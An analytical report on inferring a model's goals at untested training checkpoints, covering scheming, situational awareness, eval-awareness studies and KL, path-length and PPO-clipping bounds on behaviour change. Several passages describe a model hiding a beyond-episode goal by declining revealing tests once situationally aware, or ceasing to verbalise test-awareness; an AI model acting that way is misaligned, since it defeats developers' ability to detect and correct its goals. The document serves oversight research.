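# Bounding how much a model's goals can change between tested training checkpoints

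## What is inferred when only some checkpoints are tested

Training a large language model produces many thousands of slightly different versions before the one that is released, and developers can test only a fraction of them for unwanted goals. A claim that no model in the run ever formed a certain kind of goal therefore also covers versions that nobody tested. The natural way to support such a claim is to interpolate, inferring that if two tested versions behave alike, the versions between them presumably did too. How reliable this inference is depends on how fast a model's goals can change during training.

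Inferences about untested checkpoints have some practical importance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. Outside assessors will also be working from samples. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, access to "selected" models and training checkpoints.

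### Steps, checkpoints and stages

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. In one training step, an algorithm runs the model on a batch of data, works out whether to raise or lower each parameter to improve the result, and changes them all slightly. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one training step. A gap is the set of untested steps between two consecutive tested checkpoints.

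Tested checkpoints need not be evenly spaced. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), a study of how grammatical knowledge develops, used checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800, with wider gaps later in training. That spacing is useful for studying changes that are likely to happen early. The reverse is arguably better for studying goals, because the abilities a model needs to pursue a long-term goal, or to hide one, are likely to come late.

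Training also has stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers or actions, a grader scores them, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If two consecutive tested checkpoints come from different stages, they are separated by a change in what the model is being trained to do, as well as by some number of training steps.

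### Goals that reach beyond the episode

The goals at issue are the ones that could motivate scheming, which means behaving well in training as a strategy to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives three requirements for it:

- **Situational awareness.** The model understands that it is a model in a training process, what that process will reward, and the basic nature of the world.
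- **A beyond-episode goal.** The model cares about consequences of its actions after the episode is over.
- **A power-motivated strategy.** The model aims at reward in the episode because it believes that this will bring it, or other AIs, more power, and so serve its beyond-episode goal.

Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that applying baseline training methods to a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat better than humans would produce a schemer. He described the number as a gut estimate.

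Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the span of time over which training directly rewards or penalises the consequences of the model's actions. If a training run lasts six months, the episode cannot be longer than six months, since no update could have depended on anything later, but it can be much shorter. Suppose a developer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. Carlsmith points out that the model could still learn the goal of maximising gold coins over all time, and that this goal might earn just as much reward, in which case the reward record would not show which goal the model has.

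A developer can easily misjudge the length of an episode. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which, each day, a simple agent either takes 1 point for itself or passes 10 points to the next day's agent. A developer might naturally call one day an episode. Agents trained with policy gradients, a standard method, learn to take the point. But with certain settings, another method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that passed the points on almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignores reward from future days. A developer who relied on the label "episode" would therefore misjudge what training encouraged. Episode length can also change between checkpoints. If the developer lengthens the tasks halfway through reinforcement learning, a model's concern for next week's results may count as a beyond-episode goal at one checkpoint and a within-episode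 goal at the next.

In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith proposes looking for goals that extend beyond the training episode by studying a model's time horizon before it has situational awareness. A schemer would change its behaviour on tests of its motives, but a model that doesn't know it is in training has no reason to. The experimenter trains models on episodes of different lengths and tests how far ahead they care about, for example by asking whether they would give up some gold coins now for more later. If "later" falls after the episode, a model that cares only about the episode keeps the coins it can get now, while a model that wants coins over all time makes the trade.

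Carlsmith adds that, at this stage, the developer can also train the model not to take the trade and so remove the goal. This stops being reliable once the model is situationally aware. A model that wants coins over all time may then turn the trade down, because accepting would reveal its goal and could lead the developer to remove it. A model that chooses "coins now" may therefore have no long-term goal, or it may be hiding one well.

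Some of the proposed experiments require a model that understands time and can reason about means and ends well enough to understand the trade, a difficulty Carlsmith partly acknowledges. The useful checkpoints therefore come after the model can think about the future but before it can think about being tested, and this window may be narrow. Carlsmith also notes that a model may measure time in tokens or simulated steps instead of hours, and that its early motives may be a tangle of heuristics that only later becomes a definite goal. An early test might correctly find no beyond-episode goal only because the model does not yet have a goal with any definite time horizon.

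### The interpolation premise

Let g(t) be the rate of some goal-relevant behaviour at training step t, on a fixed set of tests. It could be the share of trials in which the model gives up coins now for coins after the episode. The developer measures g at steps t₁, t₂, and so on up to tₙ. The interpolation premise is that, for each pair of consecutive tested checkpoints tᵢ and tᵢ₊₁, and for every step t from tᵢ to tᵢ₊₁,

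|g(t) − g(tᵢ)| ≤ e and |g(t) − g(tᵢ₊₁)| ≤ e,

where e is a tolerance that the developer fixes in advance.

If a model makes the trade in 1% of trials at step 10,000 and in 2% at step 12,000, and e is 3 percentage points, the premise implies that the rate is at most 4% at each of the 1,999 steps in between. The two tests show only that the rates at the endpoints are close to each other, and even that is subject to sampling error because each rate comes from a finite number of trials. A larger e makes the premise easier to defend, but if e is too large, the premise no longer rules out worrying rates.

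Two related inferences need separate support. One is extrapolation, in which a developer tests up to step tₙ and assumes that the model stays the same afterwards, with no later measurement that could reveal a change. The other is from test results to behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats evaluations as proxies and raises the question of how well their results carry over to unfamiliar situations. That question concerns different inputs to the same model, so even a perfect answer would not reduce the uncertainty about the untested steps.

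The premise can fail through a lasting switch, in which g moves by more than e between two tested checkpoints and is still there at the second. If the second test is trustworthy, the developer can detect the switch because the two results differ. The developer may learn of it up to one gap late, but can then test any copies saved in between to narrow down when it happened.

A temporary excursion is worse for the tester. If g leaves the permitted range and returns before the next test, the endpoints agree even though the premise is false. The goal behind the excursion may have disappeared, possibly leaving the final model unharmed, or it may remain but no longer show up in the tests. A tester who sees only the endpoints cannot distinguish these two cases from each other or from a gap in which nothing happened.

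Excursions of roughly this shape have been observed in a related behaviour. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) studied an openly released family of models with published checkpoints from every stage of training. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 safety prompts, eight times each, and had another model judge whether the written reasoning raised the possibility that the model was being tested. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the usable reasoning did so. The rate was high throughout supervised fine-tuning, then fell sharply at the one available checkpoint after direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average between steps 50 and 2,300.

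Someone who had tested only the end of pretraining and the checkpoint after preference optimisation would have missed the high rates in between. Bharadwaj and Kirk joined the stages in their plot with dotted lines and told readers to take only the direction of change from them. The missed rise is still weak evidence that goals can come and go unnoticed, because voicing a suspicion is not a goal and the rise had a fairly ordinary cause. On prompts that the two datasets shared, 21% of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning voiced such a suspicion, against 8% of the preferred answers in the next stage, so anyone reading the data could have predicted some change.

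### Why an untested intermediate model matters

Developers have reason to test earlier checkpoints even though only the final model is released to users. The final model is the one most likely to detect that it is being tested, so its answers may not be trustworthy, however thorough the tests.

Let tₖ be the last trusted checkpoint, meaning the last tested checkpoint at which the model could not yet have been hiding its goals. Suppose that at tₖ the model keeps its coins because it cares about nothing beyond the episode. A few hundred steps later it starts to want coins over all time, and a test at that point would have shown this. After a few hundred more steps, it understands enough about training to see that making the trade would count against it, so it goes back to keeping its coins. At the next tested checkpoint, tₖ₊₁, the model behaves the same way as it did at tₖ.

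We would expect the same two test results from this history as from an uneventful one, so the agreement between the results is almost no evidence for one history over the other. The developer has a measurement on each side of the gap, but in effect only one of them is usable, so reasoning across the gap is extrapolation.

An untested excursion does not necessarily end in a scheming model because, as Carlsmith argues, the goal might not last. Before the model is situationally aware, training penalises a beyond-episode goal whenever it reduces reward in the episode. Even after the model starts playing along with training, further updates may keep changing its goals. But training often tolerates slightly worse performance, so a goal can survive despite causing it, and if the outcome of training depends heavily on the path taken, a goal that arrives early could become locked in. I think these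 considerations leave open whether such a goal would persist, which is enough to make the intermediate models relevant. A developer who could show that such goals always disappear would have much less need of the interpolation premise.

Even if the premise were true of every gap up to tₖ, it would not rule out goals that form later. Carlsmith describes ways a model could develop a beyond-episode goal after it becomes situationally aware. An AI trained to do science might understand its training well and only later form the goal of learning as much about the universe as it can. Or the updates might lengthen the horizon of a short-term goal because a model that schemes earns more reward. Tests before awareness can support only the narrower claim that the model did not already have a beyond-episode goal when it became able to hide one.

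### Dating the last trusted checkpoint

Situational awareness comes by degrees, as Carlsmith notes, and its parts need not develop together, so in practice tₖ is not a definite point. For example, a model can know a great deal about how machine learning works without connecting any of it to itself. It is also unclear how much a model must know about itself to hide a goal. Carlsmith suggests that a model could decide, without knowing who it is or what the date is, that performing well according to the training signal will probably serve its goals.

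The parts can be tested to some extent. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes 1,200 multiple-choice questions on whether a model can tell from cues in a text if it is in training, evaluation or deployment. Carlsmith suggests checking whether a model performs an action after reading that models of its type get reward for it. These tests yield scores, but no particular score marks the point at which a model becomes able to deceive its testers, so someone has to choose a threshold. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines call on developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set specific blocking thresholds.

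The readings are also hard to interpret, both early and late in training. Bharadwaj and Kirk found no properly formatted reasoning to judge at the earliest OLMo checkpoint, and the share of samples with it rose to 68% over pretraining. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that explicit reasoning about tests and oversight grew during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, and warns that a model might stop putting such reasoning into words. A low count late in training could therefore mean either that the model is unaware of tests and oversight or that it has stopped mentioning them.

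One cannot correct for this by assuming that models aware of a test always look better on it. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when they voiced awareness of a test. But OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

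The developer also measures awareness only at some checkpoints, so saying that it was still low throughout a gap requires a second interpolation. A cautious developer would place tₖ well before the first worrying score, since the measured rates in OLMo moved up and down instead of climbing steadily. This leaves a longer stretch of training without trusted evidence. Placing tₖ later keeps more of the test results, but some of them may come from a model that was already hiding something.

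Before tₖ, the test answers are trustworthy, and the only thing missing is a reason to believe that the model's goals did not change between tests. One view is that limits on each update bound how far behaviour can move across a gap, so a developer could calculate the tolerance from the training procedure. A second is that goal-relevant behaviour changes gradually when measured finely enough, which would make closely spaced tests a fair guide to the steps between them. A third is that training passes through fast transitions, so a model could change within a gap that seemed short to whoever chose it.

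## The view that limits on each update bound the change in behaviour

A single training step changes a large model very little. Developers choose a small learning rate, the number that scales every update, and many also shrink unusually large updates. In reinforcement learning, they usually add a rule that discourages the new version from moving far from the version that produced the training data. If each step can change behaviour by only a limited amount, then the total change between two tested checkpoints is at most that limit multiplied by the number of steps between them.

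An argument of this form would be a very good basis for the interpolation premise. It would cover temporary changes as well as lasting ones, because the limit applies at every step between the tested checkpoints. It would also need no theory of how models come to have goals. The developer would need a record of the updates and, much harder to obtain, a reliable way to convert the size of an update into the largest possible change in g, the rate of goal-relevant behaviour.

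### The length of the path through parameter space

A model's parameters form one long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each training step moves the point. Suppose that g never changes by more than L for each unit of distance that the point moves (mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz with constant L). Then, for any step t in the gap that follows a tested checkpoint tᵢ,

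|g(t) − g(tᵢ)| ≤ L × (the summed length of the updates from tᵢ to t).

The bound uses the length of the path the parameters take between the two saved copies rather than the straight-line distance, because the parameters could move away and then return. Developers can't calculate the path length from the two copies alone, so they have to record the length of each update during training, which means storing one number per step.

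Testing both ends of the gap makes the bound tighter. Let S be the path length of the whole gap. If the two tested checkpoints have the same rate, any movement of g away from that rate has to be reversed by the end of the path, so g can move at most LS/2 away. If the two rates differ by d, g stays within (LS + d)/2 of each rate.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this type in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They wanted to know whether training pushes a model towards the answers it ends up giving. At selected checkpoints they computed a score, δ, by comparing the direction of the current training gradient with the direction that would make the final model's answers more likely. A positive score means the next update would move the model towards those answers. They computed δ only at some checkpoints, so they had no measurements of it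 in between, which is the same problem a safety tester has when testing only some checkpoints.

Their Proposition D.2 states that, between steps t and s,

|δₛ − δₜ| ≤ (H₁B₂ + B₁H₂) × (the summed length of the updates from t to s).

Here B₁ and B₂ bound the lengths of the two gradients, and H₁ and H₂ bound how fast each gradient changes as the parameters move. The proof splits the change in δ over one step into a part from each gradient, bounds both parts, and sums the bounds over the steps. If the right-hand side is smaller than |δₜ|, the score cannot have changed sign anywhere in the gap. This is the kind of qualitative fact a developer would like to carry from one checkpoint to the next.

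The four limits have to hold throughout the gap, and the training objective has to stay fixed. Wang and colleagues warn that their condition on the training gradient may not hold when the rollout data change. These data are the answers a model generates for its own reinforcement learning, and they change constantly in the kind of training where beyond-episode goals are the greatest concern. Wang and colleagues also say they have not shown that their own checkpoint spacing meets the conditions. In one of their runs, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the scores for two components of the objective changed sign between steps 120 and 150. Either an assumption failed in that gap or the bound was too large to rule out a sign change.

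If an optimiser moves each of eight billion parameters by one millionth, the update has a length of about 0.09, and a hundred such updates have a total length of about 9. The path-length bound would then guarantee that g changes by at most 5 percentage points over those hundred steps only if L were no larger than about 0.006.

Nobody knows L for a large language model. Multiplying together the most that each layer could amplify a disturbance gives a safe upper limit, but this limit becomes very large as layers are added. If each of 80 layers could double the disturbance, the product would be about 10²⁴. Real models are presumably far less sensitive than this to most updates, but the bound has to hold for the worst direction that training might take.

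Estimating L instead from how steeply g changes around the tested checkpoints is close to circular. L has to be valid between the tests, and a steep change there is what the developer is trying to rule out.

Some models have no finite L. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones it picks. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a change can lower a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001. Averaging over many test prompts would make the jumps in g smaller, but the smoothness assumption would still be false.

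*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) replaces the unknown constant with a certificate. Starting from a trained model, the method looks for a large region of parameter space in which every model keeps a chosen property, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. In the simplest version, the region is a box, with a permitted interval for each parameter. If an update would take the model outside the box, the software moves it back to the edge. Every untested version inside the box then has the property, whatever data or algorithm produced the updates, so this amounts to a proven version of the interpolation premise.

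The proof is only practical for small networks so far. The method estimates worst-case outputs layer by layer, and its estimates get looser as a network becomes deeper and wider. The experiments certified a small digit classifier and, for larger models, a single final layer on top of frozen ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in a deep network the early layers could become effectively frozen, which would leave little room for ordinary training. They also certified only classification accuracy, which is a much simpler property than the content of a long answer.

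### Comparing outputs directly

The bound does not need L if it measures how much each update changes the model's outputs instead of its parameters. On a given prompt, the total variation distance between two versions of a model is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one set of answers. If the distance is 0.05, the two versions' chances of giving up coins now for more coins after the episode differ by at most 5 percentage points. Over a fixed set of test prompts, g can therefore change by no more than the average distance on those prompts.

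Training software more often tracks KL divergence, an average log-ratio of the probabilities that two versions give to the same outputs. KL divergence is convenient because it adds up along an answer: the figure for the whole answer is the sum of the expected figures for each token. Pinsker's inequality converts it into total variation:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) extends this to averages, so a limit on average KL over a set of situations also limits average total variation over that set. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the inequality holds for either direction of the KL, whether one averages over the old model's outputs or the new one's.

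The developer uses Pinsker's inequality to convert each step's KL divergence into a bound on total variation distance, then adds up these bounds. The conversion is needed because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Total variation distance does, so the distance between the first and last versions is at most the sum of the distances from each step.

Researchers have used this reasoning to control reinforcement learning for more than twenty years. Kakade and Langford (2002) studied updates that mix an old policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, with a small proportion α of a new one. They proved that the reward of the mixture cannot fall short of an estimate based on the old policy by more than an amount proportional to α². Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to policies in general by replacing α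 with the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any situation. The permitted shortfall becomes

4εγα² / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest advantage or disadvantage that any single action can have over the old policy's average, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that each later step of the task gets relative to the one before. One of their proofs imagines running the two policies side by side with shared randomness. If the distance between them is at most α, one can arrange for them to choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α.

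That part of the proof is useful for interpolation because it limits how often the two versions behave differently. The theorem itself is less useful because it guards against a drop in training reward, and a model could acquire a beyond-episode goal, like the one in Carlsmith's gold-coin example, while its reward rises at every step.

### How quickly the bound runs out

Suppose each update produces a KL divergence of 0.0001 per token on the test prompts, and that answers are 1,000 tokens long. The KL divergence per answer is then 0.1, and Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation distance of at most √0.05, or about 0.22. One update could therefore change the rate at which the model trades coins by up to 22 percentage points. After five updates, the per-update bounds add up to about 1.12, which rules nothing out because no probability can change by more than 1.

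To hold the change to 5 percentage points over 100 steps, a developer would have to limit each step to a total variation of 0.0005. That requires a KL of no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per answer, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per token. The KL limit scales with the square of the total variation, so a tenth as much change per step requires a hundredth as much KL.

The KL limits used in practice are far looser than 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In one experimental setting, Li and colleagues accepted an answer for training if the average KL over its tokens was at most 0.001, which is two million times larger. They chose that threshold to keep training stable, and it did. Developers have no reason to aim for a limit as small as 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in ordinary training.

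For long answers, Li and colleagues also derived tighter bounds on the error in predicting how an update will change average reward, where reward runs from 0 to 1. For answers of 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL of 0.0001 per token, the classical bound is 1,677. Their best bound is about 8.2, or 4.1 with some additional assumptions about total variation. The lower figure is about 1/400 of the classical bound, but still about four times the largest possible reward. It assumes a total variation distance of 0.05 for a whole answer. If every training step moved the model that far, the distances would add up to 1, the maximum total variation distance, after twenty steps.

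*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives another bound that depends on the average divergence along an answer instead of the divergence at the worst token. This helps when most tokens barely change. It can't help much with the accumulation over steps, because the triangle inequality must cover the case where every update pushes g in the same direction.

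Whether that possibility is realistic depends on the training signal. If successive updates were unrelated, many of their effects on g would cancel, and the total change would grow more like the square root of the number of steps. But training that rewards a behaviour pushes repeatedly in one direction. Anyone who argues that the effects cancel therefore needs a reason to think that training has no consistent effect on the goal in question, and limits on the size of each update do not provide one.

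### Rare behaviours and the largest log-ratio

A bound in percentage points is also a poor fit for rare behaviour. If a model makes the revealing trade in 0.01% of trials, a limit of 5 percentage points still lets the rate rise to about 5%, which is about five hundred times the original rate.

An inequality based on the Hellinger distance gives a tighter limit. If an update has a KL of k per answer, the square root of any behaviour's probability changes by at most √k. With k at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per step, 100 steps could raise the rate from 0.01% to at most about 0.65%. This is much lower than the 5% limit derived from the same constraint, but it is still a 65-fold increase.

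A limit on the largest log-ratio gives a better bound. If the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is at most c for every possible answer at each step, no set of answers can become more than eᶜ times as likely in one step, or eⁿᶜ times as likely in n steps. With c at 0.01 per answer and 100 steps, the factor is e, about 2.7, so the 0.01% rate could rise to at most about 0.027%.

If the cap works in both directions and the developer tests both ends of the gap, the limit is even tighter. The halfway point is 50 steps from either test, so the rate there can be at most 1.65 times the rate at each end. This limit is much more useful to someone looking for a behaviour that should almost never occur.

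A log-ratio cap of 0.01 per answer allows a KL of up to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the limit in the earlier calculation, so the cap isn't simply a stricter KL limit. It works better for rare behaviours because it applies to every answer separately, whereas KL is an average in which unlikely answers count for little. The advantage disappears for common behaviours, because a factor of 2.7 is no reassurance about a rate that starts at 40%.

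Ordinary training enforces no such cap. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, which makes it a hundred times more likely but barely changes the overall distribution. The log-ratio for that single change is about 4.6. If the probability of a whole answer rose by the same factor, the change would equal the total allowed over 460 steps.

### What PPO's clipping limits

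Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common reinforcement learning algorithm, may seem to supply a cap of this kind already. It compares the new and old probabilities of each token in the answers it trains on. A typical setting gives the ratio of new to old a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Once training pushes a token's ratio out of this range in the direction the reward favours, PPO removes that token's contribution to the update. Many methods for language models, including the widely used GRPO, work the same way.

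Even if the limit on each token's probability were perfectly enforced, it would not constrain a long answer much. If each of 1,000 tokens could become 1.2 times as likely, the whole answer could become about 10⁷⁹ times as likely, so the only limit would be that probabilities cannot exceed 1.

PPO does not strictly keep probability ratios within the clipping range. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's ratio further out, but the ratio can still move because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved that such updates can drive a ratio further out after it has left the range. The condition for this held in 25% to 45% of the samples they checked, depending on the task. On almost all of their benchmark tasks, they saw ratios above 4, against an intended maximum of 1.2.

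They also proved that the KL divergence can be infinite while the ratio that PPO clips stays within its allowed range. This happens when the probability of the sampled action barely changes but the probability of some other action falls to zero. PPO computes the ratio only for the sampled action, so the drop in the other action's probability does not affect it. They proposed triggering clipping from the KL divergence itself and adding a force that pushes the policy back.

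Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found the same failure when they trained agents to control simulated bodies. The maximum ratios consistently exceeded PPO's limit, but the average KL between successive policies stayed below 0.07, the limit they used for trust region policy optimisation (Schulman and colleagues). This is some evidence that updates are small in practice. But the runs were well tuned, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the result largely to how the optimiser takes its steps. Clipping can't limit the first step on a new batch, because every ratio starts at 1.

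Even a KL divergence of 0.07 is too large for interpolation between checkpoints. It allows a total variation of up to 0.19 for a single action, so after six steps the summed bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation, and no longer rules out any change in behaviour.

Language models create a further problem because they choose among many thousands of tokens. Qi and colleagues describe a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, just inside the permitted range, so PPO does not clip the change, even though 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other tokens. They propose estimating the divergence directly and blocking updates that would increase it too much. This method is closer to what a developer would need, although they designed it and set its thresholds to keep training stable.

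### Averages over the wrong prompts

The theory behind trust regions requires a limit on the largest divergence in any situation. Schulman and colleagues limited the average divergence instead, because a separate constraint for every situation would be impractical. The same substitution is common today. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still states the guarantee in terms of the maximum total variation, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* starts from a maximum over prompts but constrains an average over the training batch.

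*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses a limit on the average change to derive a worst-case limit on the loss of performance. This works because performance is also an average over the situations that the agent meets. The same reasoning would apply to g if the developer drew the test prompts at random from the training prompts.

Tests for beyond-episode goals are unlikely to look like a random sample of training prompts. They might include a trade that never comes up in the model's work, or a hint that nobody is watching. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the average KL can bound the maximum KL. Their proof uses a situation that occurs with probability p and has a KL of 1, while the KL everywhere else is zero. As p shrinks, the average goes to zero but the maximum stays at 1. If prompts like the developer's tests made up one in a million training prompts, an average KL of 0.0001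 would allow a KL of 100 on those prompts.

If the training data contain no such prompts, the constraint does not cover them. The model's behaviour on them can still change, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts.

Li and colleagues' method does not solve this problem. It discards an entire answer from training if the divergence at any token is too large. They state that discarding an answer does not bring the two policies closer, so their guarantee still requires the limit to hold in every situation the model could reach. A high rate of accepted answers is evidence that the limit holds, but only in the sampled situations.

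The software that trains a model and the software that runs it can also assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical parameters, as Qi and colleagues show. A developer who calculates a limit using the training software would need to add an allowance for this difference before applying the limit to test results from the software that runs the model.

### Answers that flip and long agent runs

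Both routes assume that g is a probability that can change by small amounts, which isn't true if the tester makes the model always choose its most probable token. Suppose a model gives "coins now" a probability of 50.01% and "coins later" 49.99%. An update that moves 0.02 percentage points to "coins later" reverses the model's answer to that prompt, so the measured rate of "coins later" goes from 0% to 100%. Testers often use this setting because it makes results reproducible, but for interpolation it is better to sample answers or record the probabilities.

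The same problem could affect a model in use. If an agent always takes its most probable action and two actions are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the parameters can switch which one it takes. A limit on how much the probabilities change therefore does not directly limit how much the agent's actions change. Such a switch is weak evidence of a change in goals, but the developer may still have to explain it.

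An agent that works for hours may produce 100,000 tokens, which tightens the limit from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per token to 5 × 10⁻¹². Early differences are particularly important because a different first action can lead the agent to read different files and face different choices. To address this, *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits on early tokens and tracks the divergence accumulated over everything the model has written so far.

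The bound remains valid for agents. The files and websites an agent uses respond to both versions of the model by the same rules, so they add no KL, and the sum over the model's tokens already includes the effects of earlier differences on later tokens. The only problem is that the sum becomes too large to rule out any change in behaviour.

### Which limits a developer could use

The table compares what each kind of limit would require to keep g from rising by more than 5 percentage points across a gap of 100 steps, with answers of 1,000 tokens.

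| Quantity to limit | Requirement | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | L times the summed length of the updates is at most 0.05 | L is valid everywhere in the gap |
| KL at each step | At most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per token | The limit holds on the test prompts |
| KL from the last tested checkpoint | At most 5 × 10⁻⁶ per token | The limit holds on the test prompts at every step |
| Largest log-ratio at each step | At most 0.01 per answer, if g starts below about 2.9% | The limit covers every possible answer |
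| Certified region | The parameters never leave the region | The region is large enough to allow useful training |

Path length is easy to record, and a developer can use it to space tests even when L is unknown. Learning rates usually fall towards the end of a training stage, so 1,000 late steps may cover less distance than 100 early ones. Spacing tests by distance travelled instead of by number of steps therefore makes better use of a fixed number of tests, although without L the developer can't convert that spacing into a tolerance for g.

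Measuring KL from the last tested checkpoint is the most promising of the output limits. The developer compares each new version directly with the tested one, so errors do not accumulate and the permitted KL is 10,000 times larger than the limit for each step. The comparison also takes fairly little compute. The developer generates a set of answers with the tested checkpoint once, then calculates how likely each later version would be to write the same answers. If a new behaviour becomes common, the probability of the old answers will fall, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one.

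A KL of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per token is still very small, and training may exceed it almost immediately. If it does, the developer learns only that the outputs have changed in some way, because KL measures every change in wording and most of these changes are unrelated to goals. Such a limit is therefore more likely to be informative when training concerns a narrow skill and leaves the model's answers to the test prompts almost unchanged.

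The developer should use such a limit to monitor training, without training the model to satisfy it. Penalising any change on the test prompts would probably keep the answers stable, but the model might learn to preserve those answers while its behaviour changes elsewhere. In that case, the measure g would stay within its tolerance but would no longer be good evidence about goals.

A bound is unnecessary for a test with a one-word answer, because running the model once on each prompt gives the probability of "coins later" directly. A developer who can check the KL at every step can therefore also measure g at every step.

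## The view that change is gradual when measured finely

Worst-case limits on each update are too loose to be much use, because they must allow for every update pushing behaviour in the same direction. A developer can instead look at how behaviour changes during training. On many tests a model scores close to zero for a long time and then improves sharply, which seems to be a problem for a developer who tests only some of the checkpoints. On the gradualist view, many of these jumps come from coarse measurement, while some underlying quantity changes steadily. A developer who measured that quantity could infer what happened between the tests.

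In the gold coins example, suppose the model's log-odds of answering "coins later" rise steadily from −5 to 5 over 1,000 training steps. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's.) The model then chooses "coins later" in 0.7% of trials at the start, 5% after 200 steps, 50% after 500 and 95% after 800. If the tester makes the model always give its more probable answer, the measured rate goes from 0% to 100% in a single step, around step 500, even though the log-odds rise by 0.01 in that step, as in every other.

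Interpolating on the finer measure, m, works if g, the rate of goal-relevant behaviour, rises with m along a known curve, and if m never changes by more than v per step. As with path length, if two tests G steps apart give the same value of m, then m can have differed from that value by at most vG/2 between them. In the example, v is 0.01, so if two tests 400 steps apart both give log-odds of −5, the log-odds never rose above −3 between them. The model therefore never chose "coins later" in more than about 5% of trials during that interval.

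The value of v is estimated from observed training runs, while the constant L in the path-length bound is based on a worst case, so v can be far smaller. The result is also less secure, because the developer learns only the average speed between two tests, and m may have moved much faster for part of that time. The view therefore requires some evidence that m doesn't suddenly speed up.

### Scores that exaggerate a change

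The best-known argument that jumps come from the measure is about model size, not training time. Researchers had reported that large models have "emergent abilities" that small models lack, with performance rising sharply at a size nobody had predicted. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these rises come mainly from scoring methods that make smooth improvement look sudden.

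Their model starts from the observation that a language model's average loss per token falls smoothly as models get larger. The probability p of getting a token right therefore rises smoothly too. If a task counts an answer as correct only when all L of its tokens are correct, and if errors are independent, the chance of success is

exact match = p^L.

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For an answer of 30 tokens, the two scores compare as follows.

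| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | 3.0 |
| 0.92 | 8% | 2.4 |
| 0.94 | 16% | 1.8 |
| 0.96 | 29% | 1.2 |
| 0.98 | 55% | 0.6 |

Per-token accuracy rises by two percentage points from each row to the next. The first increase raises exact match by 4 points and the last raises it by 25.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models under exact-match scoring, but scoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A test with too few questions can miss a low but nonzero ability. If a model gets each token right 80% of the time, it will get a 30-token answer exactly right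 about 0.1% of the time, so a test of 100 questions will most likely record no successes.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which others had claimed emergent abilities. More than 92% of the claims used either exact match or a right-or-wrong grade for multiple choice. For one model family, LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

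These comparisons are between separately trained models, so they don't directly measure how a single model changes between step 10,000 and step 12,000. But the same arithmetic applies during training, so if accuracy per token rises gradually, exact match will rise late and steeply. The independence assumption is false for real models, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer should treat the formula as a guide to the shape of the curve and measure the curve itself.

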